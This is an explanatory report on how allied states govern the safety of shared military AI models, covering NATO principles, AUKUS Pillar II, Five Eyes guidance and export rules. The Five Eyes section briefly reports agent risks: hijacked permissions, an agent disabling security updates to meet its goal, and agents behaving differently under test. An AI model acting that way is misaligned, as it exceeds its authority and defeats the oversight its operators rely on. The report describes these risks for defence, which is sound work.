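# Safety governance of AI models shared among military allies

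## What allies share when they share an AI model

Safety governance of shared military AI consists of the rules, tests and agreements that allied states use to try to keep an AI model dependable and lawful when more than one of them builds it, holds it or acts on its results. The practice is recent. On 28 April 2023, at Upavon Airfield in the United Kingdom, Australian, British and American officials watched drones fly a surveillance mission with AI that the three countries had developed jointly. The partners also used each other's models on their drones and retrained models mid-flight, and the Australian Department of Defence (2023) called both world firsts.

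### Models, weights and training

An AI model of this kind is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers arrive at these numbers through training rather than choosing them by hand. For a sonar model, the training data are recordings that an analyst has labelled "submarine" or "no submarine". The program computes a score for a recording, and the training software compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the scores mostly agree with the labels, and the engineers save the weights as a file. Anyone who has that file can run, copy and alter the model without the data or the people that produced it.

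Someone has to choose a threshold for the model's score, say 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, above which the system alerts its operator. A lower threshold detects more submarines but also causes more false alarms from whales and trawlers. Two navies using identical model weights can therefore field systems that behave quite differently if they choose different thresholds.

Engineers usually start with a base model, which someone has already trained on a broad body of data, and fine-tune it by training it further on new data to change its behaviour. "Retraining" can mean either fine-tuning or training again from the start. Fine-tuning generally takes far less data and computing power than building the base model did, so an ally that could never have built the model may still be able to change it a great deal.

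### Five degrees of sharing

When governments talk about sharing a model, they can mean any of five arrangements. The table lists them in order, starting with those that give the recipient the least control.

| What the recipient gets | Who can inspect the model | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Access to a hosted model | The provider; the recipient can only probe it with test inputs | The provider | The provider, and any government with authority over it |
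| A copy of the weights | Both | Both in practice, though the recipient has no permission to | Each, for its own copy |
| The right to retrain | The recipient; the provider too, if it gets the new version back | The recipient, for its own version | Each, for its own version |
| Joint training | Every partner that holds the weights, though each may see only its own data | The partners together, or whichever one runs the training | Each, for its own copy |

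An ally that receives a model's outputs might get a list of probable submarine contacts. It can check the list against what its ships later find, but it may not know which version of the model produced the list, or even that a model was involved. In March 2026, during an experiment on Salisbury Plain in England, a shared command hub passed mission data and sensor information between the AUKUS partners in near real time, according to the Australian Department of Defence. A contact flagged by one country's model could look like any other sensor reading to a partner that receives it through such a hub.

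Hosted access lets the ally send its own inputs to the model while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The ally can run tests, but the provider can replace the model overnight and can usually see what the ally asks it. The provider can also cut the ally off, and so can the provider's government, as a recent commercial case showed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain a licence before providing its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented because it put export controls on access to models as well as on the models themselves (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order covered citizens of allied states and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier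 models* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that sorting users by nationality proved too difficult and that the company switched off both models altogether.

DW reported that the department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Fortune (2026) then confirmed that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide. An allied navy that relied on a hosted model could have lost access to it for more than two weeks through no fault of its own.

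A recipient with a copy of the weights controls whether the model runs. It can run the model on its own machines, at sea and out of contact, and the provider can do little except object and withhold updates. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware can give the provider back some control until someone defeats them. Having the weights also allows much deeper inspection than queries do, though an engineer who reads them will learn very little about how the model will score an unfamiliar ship. A model that runs aboard a drone normally has its weights aboard as well, so the exchange of models at Upavon probably gave a partner copies of the weights, at least for the length of a flight.

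A state that holds the weights can technically already fine-tune them. The right to retrain adds permission, and often the training code and documentation without which retraining tends to go badly. Once the state retrains the model, two versions exist under one name, and the provider's test results describe the version it handed over rather than the one in use. At Upavon the partners retrained models "at the edge", on equipment in the field rather than in a distant data centre. Such retraining can change a model during a flight.

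Joint training is any arrangement in which data, labels, code or weight updates from two or more states shape one model. The AUKUS partners have built models together for robotic vehicles, which they used in 2025 to show how they could disrupt an amphibious landing. They have also built models to sort signals from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft use to listen for submarines. Joint training comes last in the table because it lets a partner influence what the model learns. This ranking is slightly too simple, because a state that contributes data and gets back only hosted access has helped to shape a model that it cannot open up or keep running.

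Allies can operate autonomous systems remotely without either side handing over the weights of the models inside them. In October 2024, operators in the United States steered systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay steered systems off the American coast.

### AUKUS, NATO and the Five Eyes

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly announced AUKUS, a security partnership, in September 2021. Its stated purpose is closer diplomatic, security and defence cooperation in the Indo-Pacific, and some experts and members of Congress regard it as a response to China's growing military power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS and Indo-Pacific Security* (2025). Pillar I is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II develops what the partners call advanced capabilities: undersea systems, quantum technology, cyber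 tools, electronic warfare, hypersonic weapons, and AI and autonomy. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro, 2024) counts at least eight working groups and lists the forms their cooperation may take, including exchanges of controlled technical information, joint research and testing, and joint production. These are the ordinary categories of arms cooperation, and a transfer of model weights could fall under several of them.

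The AUKUS partners' treaty commitments mainly concern submarines. The Parliament of Australia's *Nuclear Powered Submarine Partnership and Collaboration Agreement* records that an agreement on exchanging naval nuclear propulsion information came into force in February 2022, and that Britain and Australia have since made legally binding commitments to develop a new class of submarine. Security & Defence PLuS's *AUKUS Partnership Organization* (2023) found "no overarching binding agreement" for the partnership as a whole. The Parliament of Australia noted that a separate defence treaty between Britain and Australia covers Pillar II technologies and information sharing, but the United States is not a party to it. American legislators evidently expected many non-binding arrangements, since a provision reproduced on congress.wiki requires the President to send Congress the text of any "non-binding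 instrument" related to AUKUS within 30 days of its conclusion.

Pillar II also has no system of its own for delivering capabilities. In May 2026 the partners announced its first "signature project", on payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles. David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in Australia, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that each country will first develop payloads through its own national system, in a form the others can buy and fit, with delivery from 2027. He rejected the common complaint that Pillar II has produced nothing, and said the difficulty is how much of the work is classified. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, credits the pillar with important mechanisms for cooperation and experimentation but judges it by what it delivers. The secrecy makes safety harder to study, because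 official announcements describe successful trials much more readily than the terms on which one partner may keep or alter another's model.

NATO is an alliance of 32 European and North American countries whose 1949 founding treaty commits them to collective defence. NATO (2023) describes consensus as its sole basis for decisions at every level of committee. There is no voting, so a member cannot be outvoted. Members also have discretion over technical standards. NATO's *Standardization* (2022) defines a standardization agreement as one in which members undertake to implement a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* calls the system "basically voluntary" but notes that states can agree to make particular standards mandatory. NATO's six principles for AI in defence, the Principles of Responsible Use, date from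 2021.

The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) cooperate on intelligence, above all the interception of communications. The arrangement grew out of a British-American agreement of 1946. Britain sponsored the entry of the other three, and Australia formally agreed to join in 1956, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). Whether the arrangement binds its members depends on the document. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* contrasts two agreements between Australia and the United States. The United States has published a 1998 extension covering the Pine Gap intelligence base and clearly treats it as binding, but it has not published a general security agreement of 1961. Ministers from the five countries also meet in public, and the Home Office's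 *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) has a section on AI and national security, but a communiqué is a political statement rather than a binding agreement.

The memberships of NATO, AUKUS and the Five Eyes overlap. Britain and the United States belong to all three, Canada to NATO and the Five Eyes, Australia to AUKUS and the Five Eyes, and New Zealand only to the Five Eyes. Pairs of allies also make their own arrangements. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the British and American defence ministries were setting up a partnership on AI and autonomy to produce "trusted and interoperable capabilities". A model held in London might therefore be subject to several sets of commitments at once. None of the three groupings has a general power to force a member to test a model in a particular way or stop using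 it.

### What safety covers, and why a model is harder to govern than an aircraft

Safety has four parts here:

- Reliable performance: the model does its job in the conditions where forces actually use it.
- Resistance to tampering: an adversary cannot corrupt the training data, alter the weights or craft inputs that fool the model.
- Human control: operators understand the output well enough to overrule it, and can stop the system.
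- Lawful use: the forces that rely on the model stay within international law and their own state's obligations.

The qualities allies want in a shared model can conflict. A provider that seals the weights inside locked hardware makes tampering harder, but also prevents the ally from examining the model before relying on it. A fast and accurate model may leave its operator no time to question its output.

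Allies have long shared dangerous equipment, including aircraft, and their routines for doing so depend on engineers designing an aircraft to a specification. Engineers can say what load a wing should bear, measure whether it does, and expect the next aircraft built to behave in much the same way. Ammunition is the simplest case, since NATO has common sizes, safety rules and tests for it, and once a round passes them, an ally's gun can fire it.

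A model can't be measured in this way. Its designers can specify the format of the input and the meaning of the score, and if two allies' systems match on both, they are interoperable in the narrow sense that the equipment connects. But how the model scores a given sound depends on the recordings used to train it, and nobody wrote that behaviour down beforehand, so testers have to sample it rather than check it against a drawing. They have to test again after an update, because fine-tuning on new data can shift weights throughout the model and worsen its performance on sounds the old version handled well. The contrast is one of degree, since a modern aircraft also carries a lot of software that changes over its life. But an engineer can usually trace a fault in conventional software to a line of code and the requirement behind it, which is seldom possible with a trained model.

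### An invented example: the sonar classifier

The following sections use an invented example in which three allied states, A, B and C, jointly train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier flags sonar recordings that probably contain a submarine. A supplies most of the training data, which its navy has collected and labelled over many years. B supplies the base model. C uses the finished classifier in waters that neither A nor B has ever sampled.

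Suppose that A's recordings come from deep, cold ocean and that C patrols a warm, shallow sea. Temperature and salinity change how sound travels, sound in shallow water echoes off the seabed, and snapping shrimp can add background noise. The hypothetical classifier might score very well on every recording A and B have and still miss submarines in C's waters, or raise so many false alarms that C's operators start to ignore it. C may lose a ship to a submarine the classifier missed, or send an armed aircraft after a fishing boat because of a false alarm.

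A, B and C each have part of the knowledge needed to predict this. A knows what is in the recordings and how carefully its analysts labeled them. B knows what the base model learned before it received A's data, and C knows the conditions in the water. Each has reasons to keep part of what it knows secret, because a sonar recording can reveal where a navy listens and how well.

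## What the allied frameworks require

Before the three states in the invented example agree on terms for their sonar classifier, their officials have to find out what each government has already promised. Most public agreements among allies on military AI are political commitments, which governments expect one another to honour but no court can enforce. Breaking a treaty, by contrast, is a wrongful act under international law. Officials also need to know whether a promise covers the state that builds a model or the one that uses it, and whether anyone checks that the promise is kept.

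### NATO's six principles

NATO has the broadest commitment. Its members approved the Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. In NATO's text, the allies and NATO itself "commit to ensuring" that their AI applications follow six principles at every stage of their lives:

- Lawfulness: allies will develop and use AI "in accordance with national and international law", including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, "as applicable".
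- Responsibility and accountability: they will apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply".
- Explainability and traceability: applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through methods for reviewing and verifying them.
- Reliability: applications will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing and assurance of their safety, security and robustness within those uses.
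- Governability: people will be able to interact with a system appropriately, detect unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate the system if it behaves in ways they did not intend.
- Bias mitigation: allies will take "proactive steps" to minimise "any unintended bias", in data sets as well as in development and use.

Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reliability principle would therefore contribute the most to assuring a shared model. Suppose A and B define the hypothetical classifier's use as finding submarines in deep, cold ocean, and test it there. C's sea is warm and shallow, so it falls outside that use. To follow the principle, C would have to define the new use and make sure the classifier was tested for it before relying on the scores.

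The bias principle offers limited help with A's recordings, which are a skewed sample of the world's oceans. The phrase "any unintended bias" could cover that skew, but NATO's explanation of how it will put the principle into practice mentions only bias based on individual traits such as gender and ethnicity.

The wording leaves each ally much room for interpretation. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" qualifies three of the six principles. Verification can take place at "a NATO and/or national level", with a similar choice for certification, so an ally that tests its own model by its own procedures can claim to have met its commitment. The commitment's scope is also ambiguous, which matters for joint work. It covers applications that allies "develop and consider for deployment", which could mean everything an ally either develops or considers deploying, or only what it both develops and considers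 deploying. On the narrower reading, B, which supplies a base model but never deploys the invented classifier at sea, has made no commitment about that classifier.

The strategy is not a treaty, and NATO wrote that its principles do not affect or supersede existing obligations, so the lawfulness principle gets its legal force from treaties and statutes that already applied. NATO also called the principles a baseline and noted that some allies already had their own AI principles. The strategy sets no penalty for a breach, and because NATO decides by consensus, a formal finding against an ally would in practice need that ally's agreement.

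NATO was firmer about its own conduct, committing to assess risks or impacts before deploying AI capabilities. It said only that allies and NATO "should" develop adequate requirements for security certification, including threat analysis and audits that "stress-test" a system.

### The review board and its certification standard

NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into usable tools, because phrases like "appropriately understandable" are too vague for engineers to apply. Each member country nominates one person. Nominees may come from government, universities, companies or civil society, and lawyers and philosophers can serve alongside computer scientists. Under NATO's mandate, the board produces toolkits, guides NATO's own bodies and gives allies a place to compare practice. The board's output must not, according to the mandate, "raise unnecessary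 barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

Despite its name, the board has no stated power to inspect an ally's model or stop its use. The closest thing to a review in its mandate is a periodic self-assessment, in which the people who run AI projects within NATO's own organisation judge how well they follow the principles.

The board's main product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. According to NATO (2023), the board met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard and was due to finish by the end of the year. The standard was to include quality controls and turn the principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability. It is unclear whether the board finished. When NATO revised its strategy in July 2024, it listed "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" among the outcomes it wanted. It also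 planned to develop baseline recommendations on certifying AI. This suggests that certification was still unsettled more than six months after the deadline.

NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, but allies would not have to. They "may choose to use" the toolkits, and following the board's other recommendations is also voluntary.

It is also a process standard, which generally means it covers how a team builds and manages a system but sets no score the system has to reach. In the invented example, a team might earn a certificate by documenting its data, naming a responsible officer and logging its tests, even if its classifier misses half the submarines in C's waters. The certificate would still be somewhat useful to C, because C would know that the records existed and could ask for them.

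### What changed in 2024

The 2024 revision leaves the six principles unchanged. In slides presented that May, NATO (2024) announced "a focus on accelerating responsible adoption", and the finished text has that focus. NATO calls it vital to use technologies such as generative AI as soon as possible, where applicable. It also acknowledges significant safety concerns about these technologies, particularly in military use, and open questions about who is accountable when people and machines work as a team.

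The main addition for safety is a plan for an alliance-wide system of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which produces most of the evidence for assurance. The system would use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence innovation. NATO wrote that allied test facilities need to be able to determine whether forces can use an AI application safely and in line with the principles in various technical and operational conditions. This could be valuable to a state in C's position because a centre outside A and B would have less reason to test the hypothetical classifier leniently. But the plan does not require allies to send models to a centre or accept its findings.

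NATO wants "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces through commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process, the cycle in which members agree what forces and equipment each will provide. The revised strategy has no equivalent commitments on the safety of allies' own systems. NATO could presumably use the same cycle to ask for test evidence, since it already influences national plans.

### AUKUS Pillar II

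Australia is not a member of NATO, so only two of the three AUKUS partners have signed up to NATO's principles. Pillar II has few public commitments to fill the gap. A joint steering group of senior officials oversees Pillar II's working groups, and AI and autonomy is one of its eight priority areas. The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* quotes the purpose of the AI and autonomy work as improving the "speed and precision of decision-making processes" and defending against AI-enabled threats. The Australian Industry Group's *Developing industry capability and partnerships for AUKUS Pillar 2* describes AUKUS as "simply a framework agreement" whose practical effect depends on the policies and purchases that follow.

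The AUKUS partners do not appear to have published a trilateral text on AI safety. Much of Pillar II is classified, so they may well have agreed on one in private. The arrangements behind their AI trials presumably contain some safety terms, but outsiders can't tell whether those terms would apply to a model in regular service.

The signature project of May 2026 comes closest to a common technical framework. In the US Department of Defense's public fact sheet, *AUKUS Pillar II Signature Project*, the partners promise "shared standards, trilateral operational concepts, and common control systems" for the payloads (sensors, navigation systems or weapons) on their uncrewed undersea vehicles. Each country's payloads are to deliver a different kind of effect, and the three countries will later develop and produce more payloads together. The intended missions range from guarding seabed infrastructure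 to strike and anti-submarine warfare.

The fact sheet does not mention AI or specify how far the shared standards will go. Standards for connectors, power supply and message formats would be enough to make one country's payload work in another's vehicle. But a sonar payload could easily contain an AI classifier, and a navy that fitted the payload would also acquire the model, perhaps without its training records or test results.

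A common control system would help with only part of the problem of human control. It could ensure that a "stop" command works the same way on all three navies' vehicles, but the governments would still have to agree on whose officer may send it and whether that officer can override the country that owns the vehicle.

Delivery from 2027 would partly answer the criticism that Pillar II runs trials but fields little. In ASPI's brief of 3 December 2026, Bryce Barros argues that a successful experiment gets equipment to military users only if officials use the result when they decide what to develop further, buy and field. Otherwise, he writes, Pillar II risks producing activity without consistently producing capability, and public trust in AUKUS will be harder to sustain while the submarines remain years away.

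Barros proposes that the partners start with a shared operational problem rather than a technology. They would check whether existing equipment, different ways of operating or better interoperability could solve it, and experiment only on the parts these could not solve. He would measure success by performance against agreed operational requirements and by the time from an agreed need to first fielding, giving little weight to the number of demonstrations.

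He writes about delivery, but an agreed requirement would also help safety. For the hypothetical classifier, A, B and C would have to write down which submarines it must detect, at what range, in which waters, and how many false alarms a day are acceptable. Testers could then fail it if it fell short. Without such a requirement, a trial shows mainly that the classifier worked that day. Measuring time to fielding would work against safety, because every month of testing in C's waters would make the project look slower.

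Abraham Denmark, who played a key role in establishing AUKUS, and Charles Edel raised concerns about delivery before Barros did. In August 2025 they called Pillar II's priority areas "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*. The United States Studies Centre's *Patience please, AUKUS Pillar 2 is indeed making progress* argues that Pillar II is progressing, and that critics looking for a new AUKUS-branded product overlook slower work on harmonising regulation and making equipment already in service interchangeable. That work probably matters more for shared models than another demonstration would, since engineers cannot examine a partner's model if national rules keep them from receiving it. However, permission to share a model does not establish that it is safe to use.

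### The Five Eyes guidance

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries have published much more detailed advice, though it is for organisations in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) was written jointly by six agencies, two of them American. It covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through software tools with little human intervention. They are usually built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in the guidance and notes that it was published on 1 May and is not legally binding.

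The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In one of their scenarios, an attacker breaks into a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, takes over the agent's permissions and approves payments, while the logs look normal. Design and configuration risks come from choices such as checking an agent's permissions only when the system starts. Behaviour risks include an agent meeting its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as switching off security updates so that a server never has to restart. Agents may also behave differently during tests, which weakens any assurance based only on testing.

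Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, because one agent's false output can become another's input. Accountability risks appear after a failure, when investigators must work out from scattered logs which part of the system made the decision.

Many of the controls are familiar from ordinary cyber security. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and only the access it needs, with logs that agents cannot alter. A human should approve high-stakes actions. Operators should extend an agent's autonomy in stages and keep a known good version to return to if a new one misbehaves. Evaluators should test agents at several levels of autonomy and under varied conditions, including with and without other agents present. The agencies' most general advice, quoted in ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance*, is that until security practices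 and standards mature, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The hypothetical classifier is not an agent, because it only scores recordings and the crew acts on the scores. If C let an agent read the scores and redirect a drone, the guidance would apply directly. Several of the controls make sense for the classifier anyway, especially keeping an earlier version that C's navy can reload.

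The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", although they open the document by observing that such systems increasingly support mission-critical work in defence. Armed forces would find this advice hard to follow because, taken literally, it would rule out nearly every use of an agent in combat. The agencies also want operators to align their controls with "allied agreements", such as common principles of zero trust, the practice of checking every access request, even those from inside the network. But they set no terms on which one country's forces may hold, retrain or pass on another's model.

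On 22 June 2026 the heads of the six agencies issued a shorter warning about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they say they expect these models to transform cyber attack and defence within months. They urge business leaders to take actions that they say "are not new": reduce unnecessary connections, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for a breach.

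A defence ministry could follow the same advice to protect shared weights from theft, but the statement does not cover what allies do with them. Faster patching also carries a risk when a model is involved, because a change to the software around a classifier can alter its scores. A navy that patches within days may go to sea with a combination of model and software that nobody has tested.

Two older Five Eyes channels are closer to military and intelligence work. Defence scientists from the five countries have exchanged research through The Technical Cooperation Program since the Cold War. The program would be a natural place to compare test methods for sonar models, but it is a research arrangement and does not approve equipment for service. The Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council lets the bodies that oversee the countries' intelligence agencies exchange views and compare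 methods. Each body gets its powers from its own country's law, so an inspector in one country cannot use the council to demand the training records of a model that another country's agency built.

### The British-American partnership

On 22 September 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced the start of work on the AI and autonomy partnership between the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (*Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). The partnership is meant to build on AUKUS and help protect infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space". The announcement also reported that Britain and the United States had fired a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre British undersea drone, the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel.

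The two governments have so far published little about the partnership beyond these aims. The British government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects when Business Quarter reported on the partnership the next day. The two governments want "trusted, interoperable capabilities", but they have not said what evidence they would need to trust a capability. Both have committed to the Principles of Responsible Use as NATO members, and those principles would be an obvious place to start.

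The taskforce reports directly to the chief of the defence staff and is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, according to GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment*. The article lists automated planning and AI-enabled swarms among the taskforce's early priorities. This arrangement gives some reason for caution because the exemption, even if it doesn't cover safety testing, probably removes some of the points at which an official would otherwise ask to see test results.

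In 2024 the Pentagon was working on interactive checklists for safe, ethical and lawful AI, including a version for allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. That version could give the partnership a common definition of "trusted" if the Pentagon still offers it and British officials accept it.

Britain has been more explicit in its *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine, which names "joint assurance" as a subject of cooperation alongside co-developed models. Britain also made a pact with Australia on AI security in May 2026. In the announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), the British technology department (DSIT) describes how its AI Security Institute shares best practice with research bodies abroad. The institute is civilian, but its methods for testing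 advanced models could also be useful to defence ministries.

### Comparing the frameworks

| Framework | What it asks | Of whom | Does it bind? | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Principles of Responsible Use | Lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable AI, with steps against bias | Allies and NATO bodies | Politically; existing law still applies | Allies, NATO bodies or both | No set consequence |
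| NATO's certification standard | A responsible process for developing and using AI | NATO bodies, and any ally that chooses to use it | NATO bodies only, once the board issues it | NATO bodies | No published penalty |
| AUKUS signature project | Interchangeable payloads, shared standards, common control systems | The three partners | A public promise; detailed terms are not public | Not public | Not public |
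| Five Eyes guidance on agents | Limited access, human approval, gradual deployment, a way back to an earlier version | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | No | Each organisation | None |
| Five Eyes statement on frontier AI | Basic cyber security, done faster | Business leaders, boards and vendors | No | Each organisation | None |
| UK-US partnership | "Trusted, interoperable capabilities" | The two defence ministries | A political announcement | Not announced | Not announced |

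No outside body enforces these commitments, so the main penalty for breaking one comes from the other allies, who can withhold data, updates or a place in the next project. In the invented example, this threat would strongly deter C, which depends on A's recordings and B's base model, but would deter A and B much less.

The commitments also apply only to the governments that made them, and a model can easily pass to a government that did not. If A and B belonged to NATO and C did not, C could use the invented classifier at sea without having made any of NATO's commitments. A and B's own commitments would cover C's use only if "develop" an application were read broadly, and even then A and B might be unable to find out how C used the classifier.

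The largest gap in the public texts concerns the transfer itself. They do not settle whether C may keep the weights when the project ends, retrain them or give them to a fourth state, or whether it must tell A and B when it changes the alert threshold. The three states would have to set those terms in a separate agreement, and A would probably want to see them before it released any recordings.

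## Deciding what to release and who controls it

Releasability rules determine which foreign governments may receive a given piece of information or equipment. An official can usually apply them to a document in one step, by marking the page with the countries allowed to read it. Sharing a model requires five decisions. The releasing state must decide how to mark the training data, how to mark the trained model, whether export law permits the transfer, how much control to hand over, and, with its partners, who will own later versions. In the invented sonar example, A would have to make the first decision before training began.

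### Marking the data

Sonar data is hard to release even to close allies. According to a 2024 Breaking Defense report, republished by the Australian Naval Institute, sonobuoy data can show what a country can detect, where its buoys are and what it is tracking. Australia uses the marking AUSTEO, or Australian Eyes Only, for material that must not be shared with other countries. If A put a similar marking on its recordings, neither B nor C could receive them.

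A could also stop short of full release by removing locations and dates, releasing only old recordings, or sharing only conclusions. Nicolas Groffman, general counsel of a defence export firm, suggested in June 2026 that partners who cannot receive raw data might still get confidence levels and a way to question assessments. In the example, a confidence level would help C's crews tell a near-certain submarine detection from a marginal one.

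### Marking the trained model

Deciding how to mark a model trained on secret data is harder than marking the data itself. The Lowy Institute's *Why "Australian AIs only" is harder than it sounds*, published in September 2026, supposes that Australia uses years of AUSTEO intelligence to improve a defence model. The original files are as easy to mark and guard as before. But the model may now be better at identifying an adversary's submarine, and the marking on the files does not determine who controls that ability.

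The article also notes that several parties may supply parts of one system. An Australian application might combine an American base model governed by American law, secret Australian data, a fine-tuned version on Australian servers, and updates from the American company. Australia may then have no single object that it can mark as its own. The article concludes that the security boundary "has moved from the document to the pipeline", so a state that wants control has to govern how the ability is produced and renewed.

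Model weights are stored in files, which can carry security markings. One option is to give a model the highest marking of any data used to train it. Officials could apply this rule without working out what the model had learned. Its caution is also sensible, because attackers can sometimes recover pieces of training data from a model.

However, the rule would stop most joint training. In the invented example, A's recordings are for A alone, so the finished weights would be too, and C would never receive the classifier. If B had marked its base model for B alone, the weights would carry both markings and no government could hold them. If the classifier's alerts also inherit the marking, A cannot warn C about a submarine. If they don't, officials have accepted that something derived from secret data can be less secret than the data, and the same might be true of the weights.

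A model's inherited classification can also be too high or too low. One secret recording among a hundred thousand would make the model secret, even if it barely changed the model's scores. A might also train a model entirely on unclassified recordings and find that it identifies one class of submarine extremely well. That model would inherit no protection, though A would have good reason to guard it.

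A more workable rule would treat the inherited marking as a starting point that A could raise or lower after a review. Reviewers would try to extract recordings from the weights and work out what the scores reveal about A's sensors. They would also consider what an adversary could do with a stolen copy. Theft is probably the greatest danger for the hypothetical classifier, because a hostile navy could play it recordings of its own submarines and alter their sound until the alerts stopped.

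A could instead train a second version using only recordings it is willing to release. This would protect A's secrets, but C might get a weaker classifier, and A's test results for the full version would not apply to the second one.

These rules address only part of the Lowy Institute's argument, because a marking controls copies of a file but doesn't secure access to its replacement. According to the article, Anthropic retires its models in quick succession, so Australia could negotiate perfect access to one and need the next within six months. Allies already face a slower form of this dependence with the F-35 fighter, which needs regular reprogramming.

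### The American export exemption for AUKUS

Even if security officials approve a release, export law may prevent it. American law matters most within AUKUS, because its controls follow American equipment and technical data abroad. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, an exporter normally needs a licence to send military equipment, software or technical data to a foreign recipient. Since September 2024 an exemption has removed this requirement for many transfers among the three partners. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* sets four main conditions:

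- Place: the item must be going to one of the three countries, or moving inside one, and overseas bases and ships abroad do not count.
- Parties: everyone involved must be a national government body, an eligible American registered with the State Department, or an "Authorized User", which is a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted.
- Content: the item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
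- Scale: the transfer must stay below the values at which Congress has to be notified, and must not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

Classified transfers can qualify, though each country's security rules still apply. More than 700 British and Australian entities had become Authorized Users by December 2025, according to the State Department's final rule in the Federal Register (2025). None of the conditions concerns whether the item is safe or works well.

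The condition on place makes the exemption less useful for fleets than for laboratories. An American company could use it to send new weights to a naval base in Australia, but not to an Australian ship docked in Singapore. The final rule added a second exemption for supporting forces in the field, but it covers only re-exports, retransfers and temporary imports of items originally exported under a licence or other approval. A new model sent directly from the United States would not qualify.

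As of December 2025, the excluded list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* did not name AI. Its entries refer to categories of weapons, sensors and other equipment on the US Munitions List, so whether a military model qualifies for the exemption depends mainly on what it is for. A model that schedules maintenance for military trucks would probably qualify, but one specially designed for the F-22 fighter would not.

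The hypothetical classifier might well be excluded. The list excludes two kinds of underwater acoustic system, whether or not they are classified, along with "directly related technical data". If A or B were the United States, its lawyers would have to decide whether the classifier's weights counted as part of such a system. A novel military model could also fall into a catch-all category for items that no other category describes. Everything in that category is excluded unless the State Department has specifically made it eligible.

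Excluding an item from the exemption usually delays its release. The State Department found that, over three months, about 18% of licence requests for Britain and Australia concerned items on the list, and it processed them in 16.6 days on average. That is quick for a torpedo but slow for a model that engineers retrain every week. Governments don't need the exemption if they run a cooperative programme under a different legal authority.

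The rules cover advice as well as files. One company asked about an American firm that advises Australia on certain classified electronic systems using only Australian information. The State Department replied that if the advice itself is classified, the exemption does not cover it, even when no American hardware or technical data is involved. An American engineer who helps Australia fine-tune a model for such a system could therefore need separate approval.

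Australia and Britain keep their own lists of excluded items, and the State Department expects that the three countries' lists will never match perfectly. A model might therefore move freely in one direction but need a permit to come back. The department also refused to create a general licence letting the partners pass unclassified items on to other NATO and Five Eyes countries. According to Groffman, Australia's 2024 reforms similarly removed many permit requirements within AUKUS but tightened controls on sensitive transfers to people outside it.

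### The June 2026 directives

The Commerce Department controls a wider range of exports, including civilian technology with military uses. In June 2026, it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products that shared one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. The case matters to military allies because they may build their own systems on a commercial base model like this.

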